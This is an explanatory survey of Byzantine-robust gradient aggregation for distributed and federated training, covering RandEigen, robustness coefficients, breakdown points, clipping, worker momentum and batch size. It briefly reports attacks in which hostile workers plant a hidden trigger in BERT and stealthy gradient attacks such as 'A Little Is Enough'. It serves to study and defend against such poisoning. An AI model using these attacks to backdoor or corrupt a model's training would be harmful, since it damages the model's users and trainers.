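Lee and colleagues propose RandEigen, which filters whole gradients without building the large matrix. It changes how the server finds the direction of greatest variance and how it decides when to stop.

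The server first shortens every gradient by multiplying it by a random matrix. This is called random projection, and Zuo and colleagues use it to speed up Krum. In the tested settings, each shortened gradient has 100 × ln d numbers, where d is the number of parameters, or about 2,070 for a billion parameters. A group of bad gradients that stands out at full length very probably stands out after shortening too.

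The server then uses power iteration to find the main direction, along which the shortened gradients vary most. It starts with a random vector and repeatedly multiplies it by the covariance matrix of the shortened gradients. Each multiplication stretches the vector most along the main direction, so after about 43 multiplications the vector points close to it. The server then removes gradients with the same probabilities as before and averages the full-length versions of the rest.

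The original threshold depends on the variance of the honest gradients, which the server can estimate only if it has clean data. A fixed threshold also gives attackers a known limit to stay under. RandEigen instead stops filtering when the largest variance differs from its value on the previous pass by less than one part in 100,000. It also stops after 2f passes, or when no more than (1 − 5ε)n gradients remain. Lee and colleagues prove that, whichever condition ends the filtering, the bias is small on average over the algorithm's random choices. *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning* (2025), which uses RandEigen, still describes the convergence test as a heuristic.

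The running time grows as nd, apart from logarithmic factors, but those factors are large. Projecting twenty gradients of a billion numbers takes about 8 × 10¹³ operations, roughly 14 per cent of one worker's gradient calculation. That is about 500,000 times fewer than filling the covariance matrix, but 200 times more than computing the 20-by-20 table. The projection takes fewer operations than the table only when there are thousands of workers. The random matrix is about 8 terabytes, which is too big to store, so the server has to generate it in pieces.

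Cheng and colleagues proved in *High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation in Nearly-Linear Time* (2018) that a strong aggregator can run in nearly linear time, using a family of optimisation problems that they could solve quickly. *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection* (2019) followed with another nearly linear method, tested on data with up to 8,192 dimensions. Lee and colleagues nevertheless present RandEigen as the first strong aggregator with nearly linear running time. Its clearer advances are that it needs no estimate of the honest variance and that they tested it in neural-network training.

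### Speed and accuracy in the original tests

Lee and colleagues trained a small image classifier on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), using 100 workers and 100 steps. They also fine-tuned BERT, a language model with about 134 million parameters, to classify film reviews as positive or negative, using 20 workers and 20 steps. The table gives the results when every worker was honest.

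| Test | Measure | Averaging | RandEigen | Filtering in chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Accuracy | 94.5% | 94.5% | 93.0% |
| | Seconds per aggregation | under 0.01 | 2.48 | 37.68 |
| Clothing | Accuracy | 81.1% | 81.1% | 81.1% |
| | Seconds per aggregation | under 0.01 | 2.33 | 37.33 |
| Film reviews | Accuracy | 94.45% | 92.47% | 92.86% |
| | Seconds per aggregation | 0.01 | 1.62 | 37.68 |

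RandEigen was about 15 times faster than chunked filtering on the image tasks, but at least 200 times slower than averaging. It did not reduce accuracy on images, but lowered it by about two percentage points on film reviews.

The BERT timings are hard to accept as they stand. BERT has 512 times as many parameters as the image classifier, and a fifth as many workers sent updates, so by the paper's formulas both robust methods should have taken at least a hundred times longer. Yet RandEigen took less time than it had on the image classifier, and three of the times for the older methods match the digits results to the hundredth of a second. One possible explanation is that the server aggregated only a small part of BERT, but either way these figures are poor evidence of how running time grows with d.

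The image timings can't be scaled up to large models either. Projecting the classifier's gradients takes about 65 billion operations, which the test machine's NVIDIA V100 GPU could finish in a few milliseconds. Most of the 2.5 seconds was therefore probably overhead, and scaling it to a billion parameters would greatly overstate the time needed.

RandEigen resisted attacks well when a fifth of the workers were Byzantine. Under an attack designed to exploit chunked filters, it reached 93.4 per cent accuracy classifying digits and 92.7 per cent classifying film reviews, compared with 9.8 and 43.7 per cent for chunked filtering. Another attack planted a hidden trigger in BERT that made it give the attacker's chosen answer. The trigger worked every time with plain averaging and 6.6 per cent of the time with RandEigen. None of the attacks was designed specifically to defeat RandEigen's random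 projection and convergence test.

### What the proof covers

The proof requires that at most one worker in twelve is Byzantine. With twenty workers, it covers only one Byzantine worker, and covering four takes at least 48 workers. Lee and colleagues found that RandEigen kept working in tests with up to a third of the workers corrupted, but there is no guarantee beyond one in twelve. In the running example, where ε = 0.2, the minimum number of gradients to keep, (1 − 5ε)n, is zero, so it provides no safeguard.

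The proven value of β is √20 × (2/ε + 2). With one Byzantine worker in twelve, β is 116, while the √(εd) formula for the median gives about 9,100 for a model with a billion parameters. For a model the size of the image classifier, the median formula gives 148, so the proven guarantee is hardly tighter. The proven β also rises when there are fewer attackers, reaching about 900 at one in a hundred. Fewer attackers can't do more damage, so the rise must come from slack in the proof, but it leaves the guarantee much weaker than the ideal √ε.

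Lee and colleagues also warn that limiting bias doesn't stop every attack. An attacker might achieve a harmful goal through changes that stay small in every round, which a filter for large deviations would let through.

### Few gradients and many parameters

The bound on bias has two factors, β and V, and only β is independent of d. V can grow with the model when there are fewer gradients than parameters, as in almost all neural-network training. Diakonikolas and Kane's guarantee that the output is close to the true gradient assumes about d/ε gradients. That is 5 billion in the running example, where the server has twenty.

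*Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (Anderson and Phillips, 2025) examines what happens with too few samples. If the entries of each gradient are independent and have a variance of 1, the largest variance in any direction among n honest gradients with d parameters is about (1 + √(d/n))². This is close to 1 when there are many more gradients than parameters, but it is 676 with 16 honest gradients and 10,000 parameters. The attack described earlier, which added 2,000 to the variance, would still stand out, but one that moved the average half as far would add only 500 and could be indistinguishable from the normal variation among honest gradients.

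With 16 honest gradients and a billion parameters, √V is about 7,900, so even a perfect rule with β = 1 would have a limit close to the 9,500 error that attackers can force on the median. Real gradients need not behave this way, because their entries are related and much of their variation may lie in a few directions. Anderson and Phillips point out that if the total variance stays fixed as d grows, an average of few samples can still be accurate. The advantage of a strong rule over the median therefore depends on how a particular model's honest gradients spread, which β doesn't measure.

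Ignoring this growth in V can make filtering worse than no protection. Anderson and Phillips tested 500 points in 500 dimensions, with a tenth of the points corrupted. The plain average had an error of 2.47, while a standard filter had an error of 13.49 because its threshold assumed a variance near 1, so it kept removing honest points. Raising the threshold to allow for √(d/n) reduced the error to 1.07, about the same as averaging only the honest points. The corrected filter took 0.2 seconds on a laptop, roughly a thousand times longer than the plain average. RandEigen's convergence test needs no such correction because it has no preset threshold. But the simplified formula behind the corrected filter covers at most 16 dimensions per sample, while the running example has 50 million, so these experiments are far from the conditions of training a large model.

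### Later tests on language models

Huang, Shao and Baluta (2026), in *Watermarking for Byzantine Robust LLM Training*, used RandEigen to fine-tune three language models: Pythia (410 million parameters), Qwen (600 million) and LLaMA (1 billion). Two of the thirty workers trained on text with a statistical watermark. RandEigen gave a higher loss than averaging on the same data in all six combinations of model and dataset. The increase was 0.1 to 1.2 per cent in five of them and 5 per cent in the sixth, Qwen trained on instructions and answers.

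These tests used larger models than Lee and colleagues' did, but the computation grew less than the model sizes suggest. The workers used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small added matrices and leaves the original parameters fixed, so each update was much shorter than a full gradient. The server also ran RandEigen on each layer separately. This is a form of chunking, so the errors of L layers can add up to √L times the error of one. The effect is milder than in the older implementations because a model has only dozens of layers, while those implementations could have thousands of chunks.

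RandEigen did much worse when the workers' data differed. Huang and colleagues gave each worker a different mixture of two text collections. In preliminary tests, the filter removed every update in some rounds, leaving the server with nothing to average.

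## Accuracy lost with and without attackers

Every robust rule loses accuracy when honest workers hold different data, and RandEigen's trouble with mixed text collections is an extreme case. Some of this loss is unavoidable under any of these rules, even when nobody attacks.

### The robustness coefficient

Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, compare a rule's error with the disagreement among the honest gradients. A rule F has robustness coefficient κ if, for any n gradients and any group S containing n − f of them,

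‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄_S‖² ≤ κ · (average over S of ‖xᵢ − x̄_S‖²)

Here x̄_S is the group's average and ‖·‖ is Euclidean length. The left side is the squared error, and the bracket on the right is the group's variance. The server has no way to identify the honest group, so the inequality must hold for every group that might be the honest one. A smaller κ gives a tighter bound on the error.

The factor β in the previous section compared the error with the variance in the direction of greatest spread. κ compares it with the variance summed over all parameters, so the median's κ doesn't grow with model size. In the earlier example, the median's squared error was 0.09 per parameter and the honest variance was 1 per parameter, which gives a ratio of 0.09 at any model size, though the total error still grows with √d.

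No rule can have a κ below f/(n − 2f), which is 4/12 = 1/3 in the running example. To see why, suppose that for one parameter sixteen workers send 0 and four send 1. If the four are Byzantine, the honest values have no variance, so the inequality requires an output of exactly 0. If instead the four are honest and four of the workers sending 0 are Byzantine, the honest average is 4/16 = 0.25 and the honest variance is 0.1875. The server receives the same twenty numbers in both cases, so it must output 0 again, even though this ignores four honest workers. Its squared error is then 0.0625, a third of the variance.

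The coefficients proven for actual rules are much higher than 1/3. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (Chen, Zhang and Huang, 2025) lists earlier results that, for n = 20 and f = 4, give 2.67 for the trimmed mean, 7.11 for both kinds of median and 8 for Krum. These are upper bounds, so the rules may do better. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines κ* as the smallest κ for which the inequality always holds, and bounds it from above and below. It improves the bounds for Krum and gives the first ones for Multi-Krum, which here averages the n − f = 16 lowest-scoring gradients.

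| Rule, for n = 20 and f = 4 | κ* is at least | κ* is at most |
|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 0.33 | 2.67 |
| Coordinate-wise or geometric median | 0.33 | 7.11 |
| Krum | 1.29 | 7.77 |
| Multi-Krum | 1.33 | 4.43 |

Multi-Krum's lower limit comes from an example in which four workers send −1, twelve send 0 and four send slightly less than 1. The workers at −1 are slightly farther from the rest, so Multi-Krum drops them and averages the other sixteen to get about 0.25. If the workers near 1 are Byzantine, the rule has discarded four honest workers and kept four attackers. The honest average is then −0.25, so the rule is wrong by about 0.5.

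The ranges for Krum and Multi-Krum overlap, so these bounds don't prove that Multi-Krum has the smaller worst-case error. Multi-Krum has the better guaranteed limit, but the main argument for it is still experimental. Bareilles and colleagues cite several comparisons, including those in the original Krum paper, in which Multi-Krum was more robust and led to faster training.

### The loss when every worker is honest

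Suppose all twenty workers in the first example are honest. Sixteen send 0 and four send 1, so the average is 0.2 while the median is 0. A rule that tolerates four Byzantine workers must still output 0, because the four that sent 1 could be Byzantine. Its squared error is 0.04, which is 1/4 of the variance of the workers' values, 0.16.

Yang, Shi and Li (2025), in *On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning*, proved that any rule that tolerates f Byzantine workers out of n has a worst-case squared error of at least f/(n − f) times the variance of the gradients, even with no attackers present. This minimum grows with the number of attackers the rule can tolerate.

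The trimmed mean meets the bound exactly, with a ratio of 0.25 in the running example. The coordinate-wise median has a ratio of 9/11, or about 0.82, and the geometric median has a ratio of 1. Neither median takes f as a setting. Both always tolerate almost half the workers being Byzantine, so their error is large when there is no attack.

These worst cases require skewed gradients. If the honest values are symmetric around their average, trimming removes as much above it as below, and the median equals the mean. Skew is common when a minority of workers hold a kind of data that the majority lack.

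A skew that comes from the workers' data recurs in every round, whereas a single wrong step would do little damage. Suppose each worker's loss is ½(w − t)², where w is the model's only parameter and t is the value that the worker's data favours. Four workers have t = 1 and sixteen have t = 0. Plain averaging takes w to 0.2, which minimises the average loss. Any rule that tolerates four Byzantine workers instead follows the sixteen identical gradients, so w settles at 0, and longer training does not correct it.

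Yang and colleagues' lower bounds for training describe the same effect. Let G² be an upper limit on the variance among the workers' gradients, each calculated over all of that worker's data. In the worst case, the squared length of the average gradient, which is zero at the best model, never falls below

f/(n − f) · G²

In the example G² is 0.16, so the floor is 0.04. The average gradient at w = 0 is −0.2, and its square is also 0.04. A second bound limits how close the loss itself can get to its minimum. It applies to losses that satisfy the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition, under which a small gradient guarantees a loss close to the minimum. For these losses the floor on the gap is f/(n − f) · G²/(2μ), where μ measures how steeply the loss rises away from its minimum. In the example μ is 1, so this floor is 0.02, which again matches the result at w = 0.

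Both results are proved for the worst training problem that fits the assumptions, and the loss will be smaller on many problems. The results also can't be converted into percentage points of accuracy, which have to be measured in experiments.

Yang and colleagues trained ResNet-20, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes, with no attackers. They split the classes unevenly among the workers, so that most of a worker's images came from a few classes (α = 0.1, where α controls the unevenness). Plain averaging reached about 89 per cent accuracy. When set to tolerate seven Byzantine workers, Multi-Krum reached about 40 per cent and the trimmed mean about 10 per cent, which is no better than guessing. These losses are far larger than the 10 per cent seen with Garfield, but they come from one small model, very uneven data and rules set to tolerate many Byzantine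 workers.

When every worker draws from the same shuffled data, as in most data centres, G and the floor are both close to zero. The workers' gradients then differ only because examples are chosen at random, and this variation mainly slows training.

### Choosing f without knowing it

For most rules, the operator must choose how many Byzantine workers to tolerate without knowing how many there are. Chen and colleagues write f̂ for the chosen number and f for the true one, and analyse the effects of setting f̂ too high and too low.

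Setting f̂, the assumed number of Byzantine workers, below the true number f can remove the protection altogether. For example, if the operator sets the trimmed mean to f̂ = 3 and four workers each send 14 million, the rule drops three of those values along with the three smallest. It then averages the remaining fourteen values, which still include one 14 million, so the result is off by about a million. Chen and colleagues prove that for any f̂ below f, some rule that tolerates f̂ Byzantine workers diverges on some training problem whatever the learning rate. The theorem does not show that every rule fails this way, and the median, for example, does not use f̂ at all.

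Choosing too high a number costs accuracy. The smallest possible κ becomes

f̂ / (n − f − f̂)

This formula reduces to the earlier bounds of f/(n − 2f) when the guess is right and f̂/(n − f̂) when nobody attacks.

| Number tolerated, f̂ (n = 20) | Smallest possible κ with no attackers | Smallest possible κ with four attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | No guarantee |
| 2 | 0.11 | No guarantee |
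| 4 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 6 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| 8 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

Chen and colleagues also show that Krum, combined with a preparatory step described below, has a κ of at most 84 times the value given by this formula. This result shows how the error grows with f̂ but leaves its size very uncertain. With f and f̂ both equal to 4, κ could be anywhere from 0.33 to 28.

Overestimating the number of attackers raises the error by a bounded amount, while underestimating it can make the error unbounded, so an operator who expects deliberate attacks has reason to set f̂ high. An operator worried about a single defective GPU can set f̂ = 1, for which the no-attack error bound is about a fifth of the bound for f̂ = 4.

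### Different data and the breakdown point

A single number G is often a poor description of how much honest workers differ. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, give an example from least-squares regression, which fits a line to data. With two workers and one parameter θ, one worker's gradient is θ and the other's is always 0. The variance between them is θ²/4, which grows without limit as θ moves away from zero, so no fixed G² can bound it. They use a condition with two numbers instead:

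average over honest workers of ‖∇Lᵢ(θ) − ∇L_H(θ)‖² ≤ G² + B² · ‖∇L_H(θ)‖²

Here ∇Lᵢ(θ) is worker i's gradient over all its data, and ∇L_H(θ) is the average for the honest workers. At the best model the average gradient is zero, so G² limits the disagreement there, while B allows more disagreement farther from that model. The two workers have an average gradient of θ/2, whose square is θ²/4, so they satisfy the condition with G = 0 and B = 1.

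B determines how many Byzantine workers any method can withstand. When all honest workers have similar data, that limit is just under half. The 2023 analysis proves that in general no method can guarantee anything once the Byzantine share f/n reaches the breakdown point,

1 / (2 + B²)

Below the breakdown point, every method still has an unavoidable error. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Gradient Clipping for Robust Federated Learning*, state it for neural networks and similar models, where the guaranteed squared gradient length can't be smaller than

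¼ · f / (n − (2 + B²)f) · G²

| B² | Breakdown point | f/(n − (2 + B²)f) for n = 20, f = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 per cent | 0.33 |
| 1 | 33 per cent | 0.50 |
| 2 | 25 per cent | 1.00 |
| 3 | 20 per cent | No guarantee |

Four Byzantine workers can defeat sixteen honest ones. Suppose twenty hospitals fit one parameter, θ, that describes how patients with a rare disease respond to a drug. Four honest hospitals have treated the disease, and their records all point to θ = 5, so each sends the gradient θ − 5. The other twelve honest hospitals have never seen a case and send 0. The four Byzantine hospitals pretend their records point to θ = −5 and send θ + 5. With four hospitals supporting each value and twelve sending 0, the server can't tell from the gradients which four are lying. The same attack works if the values are 5 million and −5 million, so the possible error has no limit.

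In this example, the honest gradients have an average of (θ − 5)/4 and a variance of 3(θ − 5)²/16, which is three times the square of the average, so G = 0 and B² = 3. The breakdown point is therefore 1/5, which equals the share of hospitals that are Byzantine. An honest majority among all the hospitals doesn't help without an honest majority among those that know about the disease.

Even without attackers, the model in this example could fail to learn anything about the disease. If the four Byzantine hospitals were honest ones that had never seen it, sixteen of the twenty would send 0, and any rule that tolerates four Byzantine workers would output 0 in every round.

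Guarantees for particular rules stop holding before the breakdown point. The proof that training converges requires κB² to be less than 1. In the running example, the best κ any rule could have is 1/3, which would allow any B² below 3. The κ of 2.67 proven for the trimmed mean allows only B² below 0.375. Training may still succeed outside these limits. In a test with seven honest and three Byzantine workers, a robust method learned a least-squares model under four kinds of attack, even though each honest worker held a single different data point.

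Differences among honest workers also make attacks harder to detect. *A Little Is Enough*, a standard attack, shifts the Byzantine gradients so slightly that they pass for ordinary variation. *Stress-Testing Byzantine Defenses under Data Heterogeneity* adjusts this attack and another older one to the wider spread of gradients that occurs when workers hold different data. The adjusted attacks often did more damage than newer attacks designed for such data, and could make existing defences much less effective. Experiments with unadjusted attacks may therefore overstate how well defences work.

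A robust rule can be worse than plain averaging against a weaker attacker. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2024) considers workers that follow the training procedure but have false labels on their data. If the workers' data differs enough, plain averaging has a better proven error bound than the robust rules studied, because false labels can change a gradient by only a limited amount, while a robust rule may discard a lot of information from honest workers. The result doesn't extend to workers that can send arbitrary numbers, since a single one can move the average anywhere.

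### Mixing, bucketing and clipping

Three preparatory steps reduce these losses by changing the gradients before the server applies a robust rule.

Nearest-neighbour mixing, proposed in *Fixing by Mixing*, replaces each gradient with the average of its n − f nearest neighbours, including itself. If twenty honest workers send eleven 0s and nine 1s, the average is 0.45 but the median is 0. With f = 4, mixing turns each 0 into the average of eleven 0s and five 1s, or 0.31, and each 1 into the average of nine 1s and seven 0s, or 0.56. The median of the mixed values is 0.31, so the median's error falls from 0.45 to 0.14.

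Mixing can't remove the unavoidable part of the error. If sixteen values are 0 and four are 1, each 0 has fifteen identical neighbours, so mixing leaves it at 0 and the median is still 0.

Mixing improves the guarantee only when few workers are Byzantine. After mixing, a rule's proven κ is at most 8f(κ + 1)/(n − f), where the κ in the formula is the value before mixing. For Krum with 100 workers and f = 4, this lowers the limit from 6.3 to 2.4. In the running example it raises the limit from 8 to 18, because the constants in the proof outweigh the benefit once more than about a tenth of the workers are Byzantine. The actual error may still fall, and *Fixing by Mixing* reports large improvements over earlier defences in image-classification tests.

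Mixing also recovered most of the accuracy lost in Yang and colleagues' tests without attackers. On the very uneven data, adding mixing to the trimmed mean raised accuracy from 10 per cent to as much as 86 per cent. The best result came when the mixing step was set to tolerate only one Byzantine worker, so that each mixed gradient was an average of all but one of the original gradients. This setting recovers accuracy partly by weakening the protection, because with four attackers among twenty workers, every such average would include at least three of them.

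Mixing requires the same 190 comparisons as Krum, followed by twenty averages of sixteen gradients each. This takes about 9 × 10¹¹ operations in all, only 0.15 per cent of one worker's gradient calculation. Storing the mixed gradients takes another 80 GB unless the server processes them in slices.

Bucketing takes less computation. The server divides the gradients at random into small groups, averages each group and applies the robust rule to the averages. Groups of two halve the variance on average and reduce the number of pairwise comparisons from 190 to 45. But one Byzantine gradient can corrupt its group's average, so four attackers can corrupt four of the ten averages, raising their share from 20 to 40 per cent. Krum needs at least eleven inputs to tolerate four bad ones, so its guarantee no longer applies. Groups of three would leave seven averages, of which four could be bad, and no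 rule can tolerate a bad majority. Averaging also barely reduces the variance if similar gradients happen to land in the same groups, and *Fixing by Mixing* criticises bucketing for this weak worst-case protection.

Clipping shortens gradients that are longer than some limit. Many experiments used a fixed limit, but the 2025 clipping paper proves that no fixed limit preserves a rule's guarantee. Even when all the honest gradients are identical, if their length is 100, a limit of 2 makes the output wrong by at least 98.

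The paper proposes Adaptive Robust Clipping (ARC), which takes the limit from the gradients themselves:

1. Sort the gradients by length.
2. Calculate k = 2(f/n)(n − f), rounded down.
3. Shorten the k longest gradients to the length of the next longest, and pass all n to the robust rule.

In the running example k is 6, so the server shortens the six longest gradients to the length of the seventh. With only four Byzantine workers, at least one of the seven longest gradients is honest, so no Byzantine gradient can end up longer than the longest honest one. This shortening adds O(nd + n log n) computing time, much less than mixing does.

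ARC shortens six gradients in every round, even when all twenty workers are honest. This may do some harm, since the proof guarantees only that ARC raises a rule's κ by at most 2f/(n − 2f), which is 0.67 here. In return, ARC's error can fall below the lower bound for workers with differing data if the honest gradients are not too large at the start of training. This doesn't contradict the lower bound, which covers every possible starting point. If the gradients start out too large, only the ordinary guarantee holds.

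In experiments on handwritten digits with fifteen workers, how well a fixed limit worked depended on the number of Byzantine workers and how much the workers' data differed. When the data differed strongly and three workers were Byzantine, a limit of 2 was the best of the four tested. With four Byzantine workers, accuracy at that limit fell below 50 per cent in the worst of five attacks. When the data differed still more, a limit of 20 worked much better than 2. ARC matched or beat the best fixed limit in every configuration. All these tests also used mixing, so they measure only what ARC adds to it.

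### Accuracy on new data

The bounds so far concern the loss on the honest workers' training data. A model must also work on examples it hasn't seen, and the gap between its loss on those and its loss on the training data is its generalisation error. *Generalization under Byzantine & Poisoning Attacks* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2025) examines whether this gap depends on the kind of attack. In earlier theory, poisoned data and arbitrary Byzantine messages did comparable damage to the training loss, but in experiments Byzantine workers repeatedly did more damage to accuracy on new data.

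They use a quantity called stability. Replace one training example belonging to an honest worker, train again, and measure how much the model's loss on any example can change. That change is an upper limit on the average generalisation error. For convex losses, which have a single valley, the limit after T steps is

- 2γC²T · (1/((n − f)m) + √κ) with Byzantine workers
- 2γC²T · (1/((n − f)m) + f/(n − f)) with poisoned data

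where γ is the learning rate, C is the greatest possible length of a gradient and m is the number of examples per worker. The poisoning result is for one particular strong rule, which averages the n − f most consistent gradients.

The first term in each bracket shrinks as workers get more data, but the second doesn't. Since κ is at least f/(n − 2f), √κ is at least 0.58 in the running example, compared with 0.25 for poisoned data. With nine bad workers out of twenty, the figures are 2.12 and 0.82.

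The difference arises because a worker with poisoned data still computes a true gradient, which changes only gradually as the model changes. A Byzantine worker can respond to a tiny change in the model by sending a completely different message, amplifying the effect of one replaced example.

A higher upper bound doesn't by itself prove greater harm, because the true error could be well below it. Boudou and colleagues therefore designed a Byzantine attack and tested it numerically. It caused more instability and a larger generalisation error than the best possible poisoning attack. For poisoned data, they also proved a lower bound that matches the upper bound, so that bound is tight. For non-convex losses, including those of neural networks, they have only upper bounds, so it is not yet proven how much larger the gap is for the models most people train.

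## Extra gradient work needed to reach the same error

Random noise in honest gradients makes Byzantine gradients harder to detect, even when all workers draw from the same data. To reach the same error as an ordinary run without attackers, robust training needs either less noisy gradients or more steps, and both usually require more gradient calculations.

### How noise hides an attack

Suppose the true gradient for one parameter is 0.1, and the honest workers' values scatter around it with a standard deviation of 1. Four of the twenty workers are Byzantine. They send values of about −0.9, one standard deviation below the true gradient, varied slightly so that they don't match. Roughly a sixth of honest values are lower than −0.9, so a single round of values gives no good basis for rejecting the Byzantine ones. If the rule averages all twenty values, the result is typically (16 × 0.1 − 4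 × 0.9)/20 = −0.1, and the model moves in the wrong direction.

The attack shifts the average by 0.2, which is the Byzantine share times the standard deviation of the honest values. Unlike the noise in the honest values, this shift doesn't average out over many rounds.

Averaging k gradients from each worker before comparing workers divides the standard deviation by √k, so attackers have to stay within a narrower range. With k = 4 they can shift the result by 0.1, just enough to cancel the true gradient, and with k = 400 by only 0.01. The 400 gradients can come from one round or from many, provided the model changes little over those rounds.

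*Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020) proves that methods with no memory of earlier rounds fail to converge when attackers coordinate their gradients over time. Using history requires the same workers to take part repeatedly, which is normal in a data centre but not in federated learning on phones.

### Does adding workers still speed up training?

Without attackers, twenty workers need about a twentieth as many steps as one machine when noise limits progress. Alistarh, Allen-Zhu and Li (2018), in *Byzantine Stochastic Gradient Descent*, calculated how much of this speed-up survives an attack. Their analysis covers convex losses and workers that all draw from the same data. The number of steps is proportional to

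1/(nε²) + α²/ε²

Here ε is the target error, the gap between the model's loss and the lowest possible loss, and α = f/n is the Byzantine share. The first term comes from noise in the honest workers' gradients and is present even without attackers. The second comes from the attackers' ability to shift the result without being detected, and has the same form as the calculation above. With α = 0.2 and a tolerated shift of 0.01, α²/ε² is 400. Alistarh and colleagues also proved a matching lower bound, so no method can improve on these two terms by more than constant and logarithmic factors.

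In the running example, 1/n is 0.05 and α² is 0.04. Training therefore needs 0.09/0.05 = 1.8 times as many steps as it would without attackers, leaving out those factors. (The full formula has another term, 1/ε, which is the same with and without attackers and matters little when the target error is small.)

The speed-up over one honest machine is 1/(1/n + α²), which can never exceed 1/α². For α = 0.2 the limit is 25.

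| Workers | No attackers | 1 per cent Byzantine | 5 per cent Byzantine | 20 per cent Byzantine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | – | 19 | 11 |
| 100 | 100 | 99 | 80 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 909 | 286 | 24 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 385 | 25 |
| Limit | None | 10,000 | 400 | 25 |

When a fifth of the workers are Byzantine, increasing the number of workers from 20 to 1,000 makes training only 2.2 times as fast and takes about 23 times as many gradient calculations in total.

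The limit assumes that the number of attackers, f, grows with the number of workers, n. If f stays fixed, the ratio of robust to attack-free steps is 1 + f²/n. For f = 4, this is 1.8 with 20 workers but 1.016 with 1,000. A data centre with a few defective machines would therefore need very little extra gradient work, while an open project in which a fifth of newcomers are hostile would gain little from growing.

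Alistarh and colleagues reach their bound with an algorithm that remembers what each worker has sent:

1. Each worker sends one gradient per step.
2. The server updates a running average of each worker's gradients. After k steps, the honest averages should all lie within about 1/√k of the average true gradient.
3. The server permanently removes any worker whose average lies too far from where the honest ones should be.
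4. It applies a similar test to the product of each gradient with the model's total movement since the start. This catches workers that pass the first test but concentrate their errors where they do the most harm.

Some Byzantine workers may pass both tests, but the proof shows that those workers can do little damage. In the running example, the server needs 80 GB to store the running averages.

In a simpler method, every worker averages enough gradients in each step to make the median accurate. For ε = 0.01, that takes 10,000 gradients per worker in each of at least 100 steps, so at least a million per worker in total. The algorithm with memory needs about 1,000, again leaving out constants. *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) extends the approach to non-convex losses, for any share of Byzantine workers below half.

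The 1.8 figure is for the best possible defence. Shi, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity*, instead ask how many steps training needs when all that is known about a rule is its robustness coefficient, κ. For non-convex losses, the part of the answer that depends on noise is proportional to

κ + 1/(n − f)

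With the best possible κ for the running example, 1/3, this comes to 0.40, about eight times the attack-free value of 0.05. The speed-up over one machine cannot exceed 1/κ, which is 3 here.

Adding workers doesn't help because κ bounds a rule's error relative to the variance of individual honest gradients, which doesn't depend on the number of workers. If the true gradient is 0.1 and the variance is 1, a κ of 1/3 allows an error of up to 0.58. A rule could then output 0 in every round without violating its guarantee, and the model would never change. To rule this out, each worker would have to average more than 33 gradients.

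Shi and colleagues prove their bound for the worst rule with a given κ, so a particular rule may need far fewer steps. The gap between 1.8 and 8 shows how much the extra work depends on what the server does with the gradients, beyond satisfying the κ inequality.

### Worker momentum

The cheapest way to reduce the noise is for each worker to average its own recent gradients. In worker momentum, an honest worker calculates

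m_new = β · m_old + (1 − β) · g

and sends m instead of its latest gradient g. With β = 0.9, the latest gradient has a weight of 0.1, the one before it 0.09, and so on. If the model changes slowly, the variance of the noise falls by a factor of (1 + β)/(1 − β), which is 19 for β = 0.9 and 199 for β = 0.99. In the earlier example, the attackers' shift falls from 0.2 to 0.046 or 0.014, so the average keeps the right sign.

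Ordinary training often uses momentum too, but usually applies it after averaging the workers' gradients. That is too late to help a robust rule, which would still have to compare the noisy gradients.

Momentum takes 4 GB of memory per worker in the running example and three operations per parameter, or 0.0005 per cent of the gradient calculation. It adds no network traffic, but it introduces a delay. With β = 0.99, the gradients it averages are 99 steps old on average, so the model has to change slowly for them to remain useful.

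Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, show that momentum changes what training can eventually achieve. Without it, the guaranteed squared gradient length levels off at a value proportional to

κ(σ² + G²) / (1 − κB²)

where σ² is the variance of the noise and G and B describe the differences between workers' data. More steps can't reduce this floor. With momentum, σ² disappears from the floor and only the part caused by differing data remains. Matching lower bounds show that neither floor can be improved without further assumptions about the rule. Momentum doesn't make the remaining error shrink at a faster rate, however. In both cases it falls in proportion to 1/√T after T steps.

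The theory requires β to move closer to 1 as the learning rate falls. A longer run uses smaller steps and averages over more past gradients, so its noise error can keep shrinking.

Ruan and colleagues tested robust rules with and without momentum on handwritten digits with 17 workers. When the workers had similar data but used only one example per batch, robust rules without momentum did much worse than plain averaging, even without an attack. A likely reason is that most examples are easy and produce small gradients, while a few hard ones produce large gradients that a robust rule discards. With momentum, the robust rules did almost as well as averaging. When the batches had 64 examples and the workers' data differed strongly, momentum made almost no difference, as the theory predicts. Momentum did help ResNet-20 classify CIFAR-10 photographs under three attacks, but accuracy stayed below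 that of averaging only the honest workers.

### Larger batches

Doubling the batch size halves the variance of the gradient noise within a single round but also doubles the gradient calculations, so the model gets half as many updates for the same total number of calculations.

*On the Effect of Batch Size in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yang, Shi and Li, 2024) proves that, for a fixed number of gradient calculations, the batch size with the best error guarantee grows with the share of Byzantine workers. It also grows with the cube root of the number of calculations, so eight times as many calculations call for a batch twice as large.

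They then trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with eight workers, all drawing from the same data. Every run made 160 passes through the data and used worker momentum with β = 0.9. The Byzantine workers used the *A Little Is Enough* attack. The table shows accuracy with the geometric median.

| Batch per worker | No attackers | One Byzantine worker | Three Byzantine workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 92.0% | 83.8% | 63.1% |
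| 64 | 91.5% | 87.9% | 70.9% |
| 128 | 90.9% | 89.7% | 82.1% |
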